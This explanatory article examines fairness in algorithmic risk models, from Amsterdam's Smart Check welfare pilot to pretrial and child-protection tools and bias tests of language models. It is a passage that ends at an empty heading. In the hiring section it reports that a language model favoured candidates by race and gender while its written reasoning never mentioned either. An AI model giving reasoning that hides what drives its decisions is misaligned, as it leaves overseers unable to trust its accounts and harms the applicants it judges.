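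The city supplied counts for three datasets: the training and test data, a trial on recent applications, and the live pilot. Lighthouse Reports does not say which one produced these four figures. Dividing each group's false positive share by its false positive rate gives the proportion of people who did not need investigating, which is 40% for non-Dutch applicants and 53% for Dutch applicants, so the base rates were about 60% and 47%. Those rates fit the training and test data much better than ordinary applications, but the two false positive shares differ by a factor of 1.29, which also matches a result from the trial on recent applications. Whichever dataset it was, far more of its cases merited investigation than the city's caseworkers would normally have flagged.

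In that trial, the pre-pilot, the city ran the first model on applications from 26 April 2021 to 28 March 2022. Staff then re-examined the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. The model was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also checked its caseworkers' decisions and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

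To correct the model's bias by nationality, the developers reweighted the training data. They gave less weight to non-Western applicants labelled as worth investigating and more to non-Western applicants whose files were in order, and did the reverse for Western applicants. A common method is to choose weights that make the groups' base rates match. If 60% of one group and 47% of an equally large group carry the label, the overall rate is 53.5%, so each labelled person in the first group gets a weight of 0.535/0.60 = 0.89 and each labelled person in the second gets 0.535/0.47 = 1.14. A model trained on the weighted data is less likely to treat features common in the first group as signs of risk. This makes sense if caseworkers had labelled non-Western applicants too harshly, but if the labels were right, it trains the model on a smaller difference between the groups than the real one.

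The repair seemed to work on the pre-pilot data. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same false positive share, although the bias against men remained. The gap in false discovery rates grew, as expected when a model is changed to flag one group less readily and another more readily. The first model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and the repair widened that difference. The city had not checked for bias against parents.

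The theorems do not rule out changes that improve a model on several metrics at once, although Lighthouse Reports describes such trade-offs as mathematically guaranteed. In the first model, for example, flagging fewer non-Dutch applicants whose files were in order would have narrowed the gaps in both selection rates and false positive rates.

Before the pilot, the city published *Researchworthiness*, an entry on Smart Check in the government Algorithm Register. The entry states that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and identifies applications worth investigating better than a staff member can. Both claims were based on tests run before the model went live.

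The pilot took place in 2023, from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports and from April to July according to the register. The model scored nearly 1,600 applications, and the bias was now in the opposite direction.

| | More often wrongly flagged, by nationality | More often wrongly flagged, by sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, pre-pilot | Non-Dutch (by 30%) | Men (by 14%) |
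| Reweighted model, pre-pilot | About equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch | Women (by 22%) |

The model also flagged more applications than the old process, although the city had wanted fewer, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right than a caseworker's. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. The city went back to its caseworkers, whose decisions had shown bias in the same two directions as the model's.

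### What a changed base rate does to the metrics

Part of this outcome was predictable from the difference between the training data and ordinary applications. With p again standing for a group's base rate, the false discovery rate is

FDR = (1 − p) × FPR / [(1 − p) × FPR + p × TPR]

Suppose a model keeps its true positive rate of 70% and its false positive rate of 30% when it goes live, and only the base rate changes, falling from 50% to 7%.

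| Per 1,000 people | Base rate 50% | Base rate 7% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 350 | 49 |
| Wrong flags | 150 | 279 |
| All flags | 500 | 328 |
| False discovery rate | 30% | 85% |

The model is no worse at distinguishing the two kinds of application, but it now processes far more harmless ones, so it wrongly flags more of them. It flags a third of all applicants, while the city's caseworkers flagged about 7%.

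The true base rate in Amsterdam could be lower than 7%, because 7% is the share caseworkers flagged, and many of their investigations found nothing. The Participation Council, an advisory committee that includes welfare recipients and that opposed the project, estimated that about 3% of applications were fraudulent. That estimate excludes honest mistakes, which can also merit a check. With a base rate of 3%, the false discovery rate in the example would be 93%.

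A developer who knows the live base rate can correct for this. If only the base rate has changed, the developer multiplies the odds implied by a score by the live odds of the event and divides by the training odds. A score of 0.56 implies odds of 0.56/0.44, or 1.27. If the base rate falls from 50% to 7%, these odds are multiplied by 0.075 and become 0.096, which is a probability of about 9%. So if Smart Check's scores were calibrated on data with a 50% base rate, its cutoff of 0.56 would have selected live applicants with as little as a 9% chance of needing investigation. Keeping the intended 56% would have required a cutoff of about 0.94. Lighthouse Reports also concludes that the pilot's cutoff was too low and that raising it would have been easy.

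A higher cutoff would not necessarily have restored equality between the groups, because the metric Amsterdam chose is itself sensitive to the base rate:

False positive share = (1 − p) × FPR

The share of positive predictions that are wrong can be equal for two groups in the test data because one group has both a higher base rate and a higher false positive rate than the other. If the base rates change in live use, the shares will no longer be equal.

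| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate in the test data | 60% | 45% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 29.1% |
| False positive share in the test data | 16% | 16% |
| Base rate in live use | 7% | 7% |
| False positive share in live use | 37% | 27% |

In the test data, only 40% of group A could be wrongly flagged, so the group's false positive share was much lower than its false positive rate. In live use, 93% of each group could be wrongly flagged, so the share is close to the rate and the ten-point gap appears. This happens even though the developer has changed nothing and the groups have become more alike.

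This example shows how a gap can reopen, but it does not explain Amsterdam's reversal. Like group A, non-Dutch applicants had the higher base rate and the higher false positive rate. If the developers equalized the shares on data like that, a fall in base rates would have brought back the bias against non-Dutch applicants, but the pilot showed a bias against Dutch applicants.

If the city had equalized false positive rates, a change in base rates alone would not have affected its result, because that metric is calculated only from people for whom the event did not happen. Other kinds of shift can still affect it. In the earlier example of a bank that approves everyone with a strong credit file, a change in a group's mix of strong and weak files changes its true and false positive rates but leaves its positive predictive value at 90%. Which metric carries over from test data to live use depends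 on what has changed, and a developer rarely knows that beforehand.

### How firm the reversal is

Sampling error could explain some of the reversal. Lighthouse Reports gives the 22% difference between women and men without a significance test or the numbers behind it, though it published the city's counts separately. Readers can't tell from the total of nearly 1,600 applications how much sampling error matters, because the precision of the comparison depends mostly on how many people the model wrongly flagged. The table below assumes 800 men and 800 women and gives the range of ratios consistent with a 22% difference at the 95% confidence level.

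| Men wrongly flagged | Women wrongly flagged | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.2% | 0.92 to 1.61 |
| 20% | 24.4% | 1.01 to 1.47 |
| 30% | 36.6% | 1.06 to 1.40 |

A ratio of 1 means no difference. Chance could easily have produced the result if the model wrongly flagged about a tenth of men, but it becomes an unlikely explanation if the model wrongly flagged a fifth or more. Uneven numbers of men and women would widen all three intervals. The counts also covered eight ways of dividing the applicants, including three age cutoffs and two definitions of parenthood, and that many comparisons will occasionally produce a large difference by chance. Lighthouse Reports describes the nationality gap in the pilot as substantial, which would make chance a less convincing explanation, but the same questions apply to that gap.

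Smart Check's project manager, Paul de Koning, told reporters that the city could not rule out that the model was discriminating, and that he would have liked about another 12 months to test and refine it. A larger sample would have shown whether the gaps were real, but it would also have meant investigating more people because of a model that might be biased.

If the reversal was real, a change in the mix of applications is one possible cause. Suppose a model wrongly flags 10% of simple harmless applications and 50% of complicated harmless ones, regardless of the applicant's group.

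| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Complicated share of harmless applications, test data | 60% | 35% |
| False positive rate, test data | 34% | 24% |
| Complicated share of harmless applications, live use | 30% | 50% |
| False positive rate, live use | 22% | 30% |

The gap reverses although the model treats every type of application as before. Something like this could have happened in Amsterdam, because the training data contained only people whom caseworkers had chosen to investigate. If caseworkers tended to investigate migrants with complicated files and Dutch people with all kinds of files, each group's mix of files in the training data would have differed from its mix among all applicants. No published evidence shows that caseworkers did this.

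The reweighting may also have overcorrected. The developers set the weights using past labels. If those labels exaggerated the difference between the groups less than the developers thought, the weights could have pushed the model too far. The employees who judged the flags may also have affected the result. According to the register, one enforcement employee checked whether each flagged application deserved investigation, a second investigated it, and a third made the final decision. A group's false positive share can therefore rise because the model flags more of its members or because employees dismiss more of the flags, and the share alone does not show which happened.

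Accounts differ on whether the pilot allowed a comparison with caseworkers. Pulitzer Center describes a human reviewing the same applications. Lighthouse Reports states that the model fully replaced the old screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the pilot could show that the model's errors were unequal, but not whether caseworkers would have treated the same applicants better.

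The reporters could not calculate the figures themselves, because European data protection law prevented the city from releasing individual records. Instead, they sent the city their tests, and officials ran them and returned totals. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this arrangement as the first of its kind, to the newsroom's knowledge. The reporters had to trust the city not to alter the numbers, and they saw no sign that it had. They were more concerned that the city could not reproduce its own work. It could not recreate its original split between training and test data, and its new figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its earlier bias report by more than rounding would explain, though they led to the same conclusions.

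### Other places and later years

The Amsterdam pilot was short and covered only one city, so it cannot show how common such changes are. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) built a much larger set of test data from US census surveys, covering every state and several years. When they trained a model in one state to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 and tested it in the others, both its accuracy and its gaps between racial groups varied unpredictably. Adjusting the model to meet a fairness criterion in the first state did not ensure that it met the criterion elsewhere. Across years, the gaps were more stable than the accuracy.

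Hospitals face the same problem when they adopt a model developed elsewhere. *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) examined two medical applications and found that real shifts can be more complex than researchers usually assume. The adopting hospital may differ in its patients' ages, how common a disease is and how staff record it, all at once. A correction designed for only one of these changes, such as the base-rate adjustment above, can then fail.

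Patients and care can also change while a model stays in one health system. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* uses the term fairness drift for performance that changes over time by different amounts in different groups. Developers already retrain clinical models when overall accuracy declines, but this may not correct fairness drift.

*Emerging algorithmic bias* examines how model performance for different groups changed over time, using 1,739,666 operations at US Department of Veterans Affairs facilities. The researchers trained models on 2013 data to predict whether a patient would be readmitted, die or develop pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They then measured performance by race and sex in every quarter from 2014 to 2023, both for the original models and for versions they updated to keep overall performance steady.

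Fairness drift appeared in both versions. Updating changed overall performance more than it changed the gaps between groups. When the gaps had been stable, an update could widen them, narrow them or leave them unchanged. When they had been drifting, an update sometimes restored the earlier balance and sometimes made the gaps worse. This makes sense because retraining aims to reduce total error, which can often be done most easily by improving predictions for the largest group.

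The study is exploratory and makes many comparisons. Forty quarters, three outcomes and two characteristics give 240 gaps, before counting the different measures of performance. Some of the change from one quarter to the next must be noise, especially for rare outcomes in small groups. Even so, an updated model is in effect a new model, so a hospital can't assume that an earlier fairness result still applies.

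### Language models and their many uses

Smart Check and the surgical models each had one task, so a developer could at least try to collect test cases that resembled live ones. A large language model, which generates text in response to instructions, may screen job applicants in one company and write teaching materials in another. Developers commonly test such models for bias with standard sets of short questions. One set, the Bias Benchmark for QA, gives a model a little information about some people and tests whether it relies on stereotypes to answer a question about them. Google and Anthropic have used it to evaluate their models.

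Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, examined whether standard tests for bias linking gender to occupation predict a model's behavior in more realistic work. They studied seven models (three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 and four of Google's Flan-PaLM). In one standard test, the model read a sentence such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients" and had to work out whom the pronoun meant. The researchers compared its success on sentences that matched gender stereotypes and sentences that contradicted them. In the other, the model continued a fragment such as "accountant is", and they compared the probabilities of male and female words.

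For the realistic tasks, the models wrote bedtime stories about a child who grows up to have a given job, short profiles of imaginary users of a product, and reading exercises for people learning English. The researchers used 40 occupations, half with mostly male workers and half with mostly female workers. For each task and occupation, they generated 30 texts from each Llama model and 64 from each Flan-PaLM model, then used pronouns to classify each text as about a man or a woman.

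Three numbers summarize the results. Neutrality is the average distance from an even split between men and women, ignoring direction, so lower is better. Skew keeps the direction and shows whether the model favours men overall. Stereotype is the average difference between the share of texts that match an occupation's usual gender and the share that contradict it. Three imaginary models show how much these numbers can differ.

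| | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes only about men | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always follows the stereotype | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Splits every occupation evenly | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the standard tests, the middle-sized of the three Llama models, with 13 billion parameters, was the least biased on all three measures. In the realistic tasks, it was the least biased in only two of the nine combinations of task and measure: neutrality in the reading exercises and skew in the bedtime stories. A size chosen at random would be the least biased in three of the nine on average. The results for Flan-PaLM were similar. Results also differed among the realistic tasks, so a good result for bedtime stories did little to predict the result for user profiles, even with the same measure and the same kind of bias.

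The published version of the study, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025), reports no significant correlation between the standard measures and those for longer texts. The study could have missed a moderate relationship, because with seven models a correlation has to exceed about 0.75 to be significant at the 5% level. But a company that relies on a standard test needs evidence that the test predicts bias in its own product, and this study found no such evidence.

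Lum and colleagues acknowledge that their realistic tasks only partly reflect real use. They wrote the prompts themselves instead of collecting them from users, and they considered only two genders. They measured the stories but not their effect on the children who hear them, so the harm remains an assumption.

In earlier studies of hiring, researchers gave language models pairs of résumés that differed only in the race or gender suggested by the name, and found that an instruction not to discriminate could remove nearly all of the bias. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, repeated this kind of test and then added details that a real employer might include: the company's name, the job's location, a description of the company's culture from its public careers page, and in some cases an instruction to accept only candidates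 in the top 10%.

The tests covered commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and four models with public weights. The résumés were real ones from information technology, with the names changed. Every condition included an instruction against bias in one of four wordings, and the main results are averages over all four.

In the simple setting, the gaps in interview rates between Black and white candidates were below 2 percentage points for the four public models. Adding Meta's company details raised the gap for one of them, Mistral Small, from 2 points to 11. The three commercial models had gaps of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer yes or no. The largest gap in the main tests was 12 points, and it reached 15 with some wordings of the instruction. Whenever a bias appeared, it favored Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

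Karvonen and Marks found a bias of similar size after removing the phrases about diversity that came from Meta's careers page, so those phrases do not seem to explain it. When they asked the commercial models to reason in writing before deciding, the gap disappeared, but it returned when they added the instruction to accept the top 10%. An employer who tested one version of its prompt could therefore get a different result after changing a single sentence.

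Reading the models' reasoning did not help detect the bias. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet recommended Black and female candidates for interview 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Its decision on 63 résumés changed when only the demographic signal changed, yet its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. Removing names would not be enough to prevent the bias, because the public models also favored otherwise identical candidates who listed an affiliation with a historically Black university.

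The seriousness of an 11-point gap in recommendation rates depends on the metric. If a model recommends 50% of one group and 39% of another, the impact ratio is 0.78, just below the four-fifths guideline. With rates of 90% and 79%, the gap is the same but the ratio is 0.88, which meets the guideline. Neither ratio measures who gets an interview, which also depends on whether recruiters follow the recommendations.

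Karvonen and Marks had more success with changing the models' internal calculations. As a language model processes text, it represents each piece of it as a long list of numbers. They averaged these lists over examples that signalled Black and white people, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction associated with race. They did the same for gender. While the model was assessing résumés, they moved its position along each direction to the midpoint between the groups. For a list of numbers v, a direction u of length one and a midpoint b, the new list is

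v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b) × u

where ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far v extends along u. This reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually to below 1, including when only a university affiliation hinted at race. The directions came from artificial examples, so the method carried over to real résumés it had not been fitted to. It lowered the models' scores on a general knowledge test by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. An employer can use it only with access to a model's internals, which commercial providers do not normally give their customers.

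These tests still left out much of real hiring. Most of the prompts contained no detailed job description, and the study compared only Black with white candidates and male with female candidates. AI companies have released newer models since both studies, so the measured gaps may not hold for the models employers use now. A low score from the simpler tests may not hold either, because adding company details overturned that result.

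## How human decision-makers change a model's disparities

Most public bodies that use risk models leave the final decision to a person. A judge or caseworker sees the model's output and can act against it, so a disparity in the output can grow, shrink or reverse before it affects anyone. What happens to the disparity depends partly on how the organisation sets up the decision. Some tools show only a number, while others add a recommendation, such as release without bail, or a default that takes effect unless someone objects. Some organisations let staff override the tool freely, while others require a supervisor's approval.

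Suppose a tool assesses 1,000 defendants in each of two groups and recommends release for 700 in each. Judges then detain some of the people it recommended for release and release some of the others.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Tool recommends release | 700 | 700 |
| Judges detain anyway | 70 (10%) | 210 (30%) |
| Tool recommends detention | 300 | 300 |
| Judges release anyway | 60 (20%) | 60 (20%) |
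| Released in the end | 690 | 550 |

The tool's recommendations have an impact ratio of 1, so an audit of its selection rates would find no disparity, but the judges' decisions have a ratio of just under 0.80.

More generally, let r be the share of a group for whom the tool recommends release, h the share of those recommendations that judges reverse, and l the share of detention recommendations they reverse. The share released is then

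r × (1 − h) + (1 − r) × l

Suppose judges reverse some recommendations to release and some recommendations to detain, and each reversal rate is the same in both groups. The gap in releases then equals the gap in recommendations multiplied by one minus the sum of the two reversal rates. If those rates are 10% and 20%, a 20-point gap in recommendations becomes a 14-point gap in releases, even if the judges never notice any bias. A judge who ignored the tool and tossed a coin would remove the gap completely, so a smaller gap after human review is weak evidence that the reviewers corrected the model.

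### Judges in Kentucky and Virginia

In 2011, Kentucky became one of the first states to require judges to use a risk assessment before trial (The Intercept, 2020), as part of a package meant to reduce incarceration. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), a US legal organisation, the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the recommendations, but it rose by only four, from 63% to 67%.

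*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, summarises a 2019 study in which the economist Alex Albright traced a wider racial gap in incarceration to differences in how judges responded to the recommendations. Judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often. Judges also overrode predictions of low or moderate risk more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

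Differences between counties in how often judges follow a model's recommendations can create a racial gap even if every judge treats Black and white defendants alike. Suppose judges in a mostly white county follow 90% of release recommendations, and judges in a more diverse county follow 60%. If 80% of the state's white defendants and 30% of its Black defendants appear in the first county, and the rest appear in the second, judges statewide follow 84% of release recommendations for white defendants and 69% for Black defendants. Training judges not to discriminate would not close this 15-point gap.

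How a tool words its output also affects decisions. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) separates the effect of a recommendation from that of the risk prediction behind it, using the fact that Kentucky's judges received explicit recommendations in some cases and not in others. A recommendation to be lenient increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation makes a mistake less damaging for the judge, who can share the blame if a released defendant commits a crime.

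To reduce its prison population, Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing people convicted of less serious nonviolent felonies. The score estimates a person's chance of a new felony conviction within three years of release. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges changed their sentencing in response to the score, but found no detectable fall in incarceration or improvement in public safety.

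Defendants who scored just above the cutoff for low risk received sentences about 1.75 months longer than those just below it, compared with an average of 10.7 months (Stevenson and Doleac 2023, *Online Appendix*). So the score affected sentences, but judges treated people with the same score differently.

| Difference in sentence length at the same risk score | Black defendants | Young defendants |
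|---|---|---|
| No other adjustment | 27% longer | 25% shorter |
| Same recommended sentence under the state's guidelines | 15% longer | 24% shorter |
| Same guideline sentence and same judge | 12% longer | 23% shorter |

Most of the racial difference that remains after adjusting for the guidelines is between defendants who faced the same judge, so harsher judges in some places explain little of it, unlike in the county example above. The abstract of an earlier version, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019), reports that judges were more likely to follow the score's recommendations for leniency when defendants were white.

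Judges' freedom to depart from the score's recommendations also helped young people. When Stevenson and Doleac (2019) simulated judges who always followed the recommendations, the largest change was more incarceration of defendants under 23 relative to older ones. They read this as a sign that judges had aims besides preventing reoffending, and many people would regard youth as a reason for mercy even though young people reoffend more. Racial disparities might have risen slightly if judges had always followed the score, so removing their discretion would not have been an obvious remedy for the racial gap.

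It is also unclear whether introducing the score changed that gap. Stevenson and Doleac compared how sentences changed for Black defendants and for other defendants, then subtracted the same difference among people whose offences made them ineligible for the score. Using six years of data, they estimated that Black defendants' sentences became about 6% longer relative to those of other defendants, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% shorter to 15% longer. Using two years of data, they estimated that Black defendants' sentences became 3% shorter in relative terms. These results rule out a very large change, but not a moderate increase.

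### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of suspected child maltreatment the county should investigate. About 13.5% of the county's population is Black, but half of the reports involve a Black child. In August 2016 the county gave the staff the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores each report from 1 to 20 based on the risk that a court will remove a child from home within two years. The tool uses a family's past contact with child protection, the courts, jails and other county services, but not race.

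The most detailed study of the tool's effect on racial disparities is by Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*. As they describe it, what a screener sees depends on the score:

- If a score is above 17 and at least one child is 16 or younger, the screener sees a "high risk" notice instead of a number. The county investigates by default, and a supervisor must approve any decision not to.
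- For some low scores in families without young children, the screener sees a recommendation not to investigate, which they can override without approval. The county added this notice in November 2018.
- For all other referrals, the screener sees the highest score of any child in the household and decides without a default.

State law requires an investigation of every referral that alleges abuse, so the tool affects only other referrals, most of which allege neglect. Investigators never see the score, so the tool can change how many children are removed from their homes only by changing which families the county investigates.

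Rittenhouse and colleagues compared 79,725 neglect referrals from before and after the launch. Before it, screeners sent referrals involving Black children for investigation 10.9 percentage points more often than those involving white children but no Black children. After the launch, this gap was 3.3 points smaller, because the investigation rate fell by 4.0 points for referrals involving Black children and by only 0.7 points for the others. Among referrals with the same score and similar allegations, the gap was 6.4 points before the launch and fell by 3.1 points afterward.

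The gap fell most among referrals with scores of 18 to 20, by 6.0 points from 9.2. The default to investigate could explain this, because it leaves less room for a screener's own inclinations. Differences between individual screeners also narrowed. In yearly estimates, the overall gap fell sharply in 2016 and then partly returned, while the reduction among high-risk referrals lasted.

Attributing the change to the tool requires assuming that investigation rates for Black and white referrals would otherwise have followed the same trend. Another effort to reduce disparities in the same years would break this assumption. So might the opioid crisis, which mainly affected white communities, though the researchers adjusted for drug-related allegations. They found no consistent trend in the gap before the tool's launch, but their quarterly estimates are noisy.

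A better comparison is possible for removals from home. The county investigates every abuse referral with or without the tool, so those referrals show how racial gaps were changing for other reasons. After adjusting for the type of case, the gap in removals within three months fell by 1.8 points for neglect referrals and 0.1 for abuse referrals. The difference, 1.7 points, is 48% of the original gap. It is statistically significant only at the 10% level, and its 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of 3.5 points to a very slight increase. The comparison still assumes that, without the tool, the gap would have changed by the same amount for both kinds of referral.

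The county could have narrowed the gap by leaving Black children in danger, so Rittenhouse and colleagues counted two kinds of error, using removals within six months. A false negative is a referral that the county did not investigate but that still ended in a removal. A false positive is a referral that the county investigated but that did not end in a removal. The percentages below are shares of all referrals, like Amsterdam's false positive share.

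| | White, before | White, after | Black, before | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False negatives | 1.5% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.7% |
| False positives (no removal) | 37.0% | 35.6% | 42.8% | 41.2% |
| False positives (no confirmed allegation) | 21.7% | 17.8% | 24.8% | 20.2% |

All of these errors became less common in both groups. But caseworkers and courts decide on removals, and their decisions may be biased. A child who suffers unnoticed at home never counts as a false negative, and a family that an investigation helps to stay together counts as a false positive. The developers also trained the tool to predict removal, so the researchers are judging its effects with the same proxy label. The researchers argue that the tool is unlikely to have changed how often investigators make mistakes about removal, so changes over time are still informative. This argument supports the comparison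 between years more strongly than the comparison between Black and white families.

Two of the three researchers, Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein, also had a stake in the result because the county had hired them to build the tool. Both still work with the county on other projects. They disclose these ties, along with interests in a data analytics company. Outside researchers can request the same data from the county, and two other teams have analysed data from earlier years.

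### Three estimates from one county

Fogliato and colleagues examined 23,626 referrals from January 2015 to December 2017 and found that the launch left the racial gap unchanged. The share that screeners sent for investigation fell from 68% to 62% for referrals involving a Black child and from 59% to 53% for other referrals.

Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and others published a further analysis in 2022. The county then told them that some of their data misidentified children, and sent corrected files. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) reran the whole analysis, counting individual children rather than referrals, in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*.

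| Black-white gap in investigation rates | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Rittenhouse and colleagues, 2010–2019 | 10.9 points | 7.6 points |
| Fogliato and colleagues, 2015–2017 (Black and all others) | 9 points | 9 points |
| Stapleton and colleagues, corrected data, 2015–2018 | 7.8 points | 7.1 points |

None of the three teams found that the tool widened the gap, but they disagree about whether it narrowed. Sampling error may explain some of the disagreement. If half of Fogliato and colleagues' referrals involved a Black child, chance could shift their estimate of the change by about 2.5 points in either direction, and the reduction in the longest study could be as small as 1.9 points. The teams also excluded different referrals and used different starting years. Timing alone doesn't explain the disagreement, because Rittenhouse and colleagues found the sharpest fall in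 the launch year, which the shorter studies also cover.

Stapleton and colleagues first found that the share of all reported children that the county investigated rose by about 10 percentage points after the launch, but in the corrected data the share hardly changed.

### What the score would have done alone

Cheng and colleagues mainly asked what would have happened if the county had followed the score automatically. In the corrected data, investigating every child the tool rated high risk would have meant investigating 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. Screeners who used the tool investigated 50.2% of Black children and 43.1% of white children, a gap of 7.1 points. Stapleton and colleagues conclude that the screeners reduced the tool's disparity by 10.8 points.

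This comparison changes two things at once, because the automatic rule would also have sent many more children for investigation. Fogliato and colleagues therefore chose a cutoff that kept the total number of investigations the same. The score alone would then have sent 66% of referrals involving Black children for investigation and 51% of other referrals. This 15-point gap is still well above the nine points they found in the screeners' decisions. The score alone would also have produced an 11-point gap between poorer and other neighbourhoods, compared with one point when screeners decided.

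Rittenhouse and colleagues reply that this exercise is purely theoretical, because the county never designed the tool to work without a person. That objection is fair if the question is how the tool affected families in Allegheny County. The exercise is still useful to an agency considering automating the decision or wanting to know how much its low disparity depends on its staff.

The two sets of findings are compatible. By the longest study's figures, screeners produced a gap of 10.9 points without the tool and 7.6 points with it. The score alone would have produced a much larger gap. Screeners using the tool can produce a smaller gap than either would alone if the tool and the screeners tend to single out different Black families. For example, a long history with public agencies may raise a family's score even when the current report describes nothing serious, and a screener who has heard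 the call can disregard the score.

But the screeners may not have corrected anything specific to race. Suppose they declined to investigate 37% of the children whom the automatic rule would have selected and investigated 23% of the others, with the same percentages for Black and white children. The formula at the start of this section would then give investigation rates of 50.2% for Black children and 43.0% for white children, almost exactly the rates in the corrected data. Fogliato and colleagues also found no sign that screeners responded differently to the score depending on a child's race. Their explanation is that screeners rely on information besides the score.

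It is uncertain whether this information made the decisions more accurate. In the original data, the score alone would have been correct for 51.0% of children, and the screeners were correct for 46.5%. After the correction, the score's figure fell to 48.4% and the screeners' rose to 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate. They also point out that these figures measure how well decisions predicted removals, which screeners were not trying to do.

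### When the score was wrong

A technical fault let researchers see whether screeners followed the tool blindly. After the launch, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, for instance for a family's past involvement with child welfare, so the tool displayed the wrong score. Some smaller score differences arose because the county later updated the case records.

Fogliato and colleagues compared the displayed scores with recalculated ones for 10,946 referrals. The two matched exactly in only 22%, and the displayed score was too low in 53%, though usually by a small amount. A larger problem was that the notice making investigation the default was missing from 1,958 (69%) of the 2,849 referrals that should have shown it.

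Screeners nevertheless investigated these referrals about as often as the ones that did show the notice. Among referrals with the same recalculated risk, they also investigated those with scores that were too low more often than those with correct scores. When they investigated these underscored referrals, the county was more likely to offer services to the family or reopen an old case, which suggests that the concern was real. Screeners still had the caller's account and the original records, and many had learned the job before the tool existed.

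The fault did not affect referrals at random, so those scored too low may have been more serious in ways any screener would notice. The evidence shows that screeners used other information, but not how well they would handle errors that are harder to spot. A high-risk notice also appeared by mistake on 41 referrals. Screeners seemed to investigate these more often than similar referrals, and the investigations seemed to lead to services less often. That would fit automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine despite evidence that it is wrong, but 41 cases are too few to be sure.

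These figures make it less clear that the default caused most of the reduction in disparity. In the first 17 months, screeners never saw most of the notices that should have triggered it, and their decisions on those referrals look much the same. Rittenhouse and colleagues describe the fault as affecting only a small fraction of referrals, which is hard to reconcile with these counts. They use recalculated scores throughout, so the fault does not distort their risk groups, but it did affect what screeners saw for the referrals in those groups. The default may have mattered more in later years, or the launch may have made screeners pay more attention to family history whether or not a notice appeared.

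### A randomised trial in Colorado

In a before-and-after study, some other change in the same period could always explain the result. A randomised trial avoids this problem, and Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran one in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams of about five social workers could see a score from 1 to 20, like Allegheny's, for about half of the reported families, chosen at random, and saw no score for the rest. There was no default, and the teams did not have to consult the tool, but their notes recorded the score in at least 73% of the cases where it was available. Vaithianathan and colleagues also built this tool, but she is not an author of the trial.

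The trial covered 4,681 children and measured harm with statewide hospital records, which avoids judging a child protection agency by its own later decisions. Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions involving injuries, although that result alone is significant only at the 10% level. An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which is significant at the 5% level. The teams investigated about the same share of families as before, so they must have made better choices about which families to visit.

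They did not do this by following the score. Families with high scores were no more likely to face an investigation than families with low ones, and access to the tool barely changed that. The notes show that teams with access to the score talked more about who had custody, siblings, and what had changed since earlier reports. Grimon and Mills suggest that a quick summary of a family's history freed workers to concentrate on the current report. The benefits were greatest in complicated cases.

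The racial results are striking but come from few families. Without the tool, teams investigated Black children with below-average risk scores 60 percentage points more often than other children with similar scores. With the tool, the rates were comparable. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23. Since an average report lists more than two children, 23 children could come from about ten families. Across all Black children, investigations fell by an estimated 13 percentage points, but that estimate was imprecise.

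Grimon and Mills also estimate that the tool reduced differences in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income by half or more, but none of these reductions is statistically significant. In earlier versions of the paper, they reported a highly significant joint result, which they later traced to an error in how they had used their statistics software. The trial gives good evidence that a score can help workers protect children without increasing the number of investigations, but only suggestive evidence about its effect on racial disparity.

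Even so, it is larger than the main comparable trial in a court. Imai and colleagues tested a pretrial risk score in Dane County, Wisconsin, but with only one judge, as Grimon and Mills note. Even if hundreds of defendants are randomised, a trial with one judge leaves open whether another judge would have used the score in the same way.

### Why the results differ

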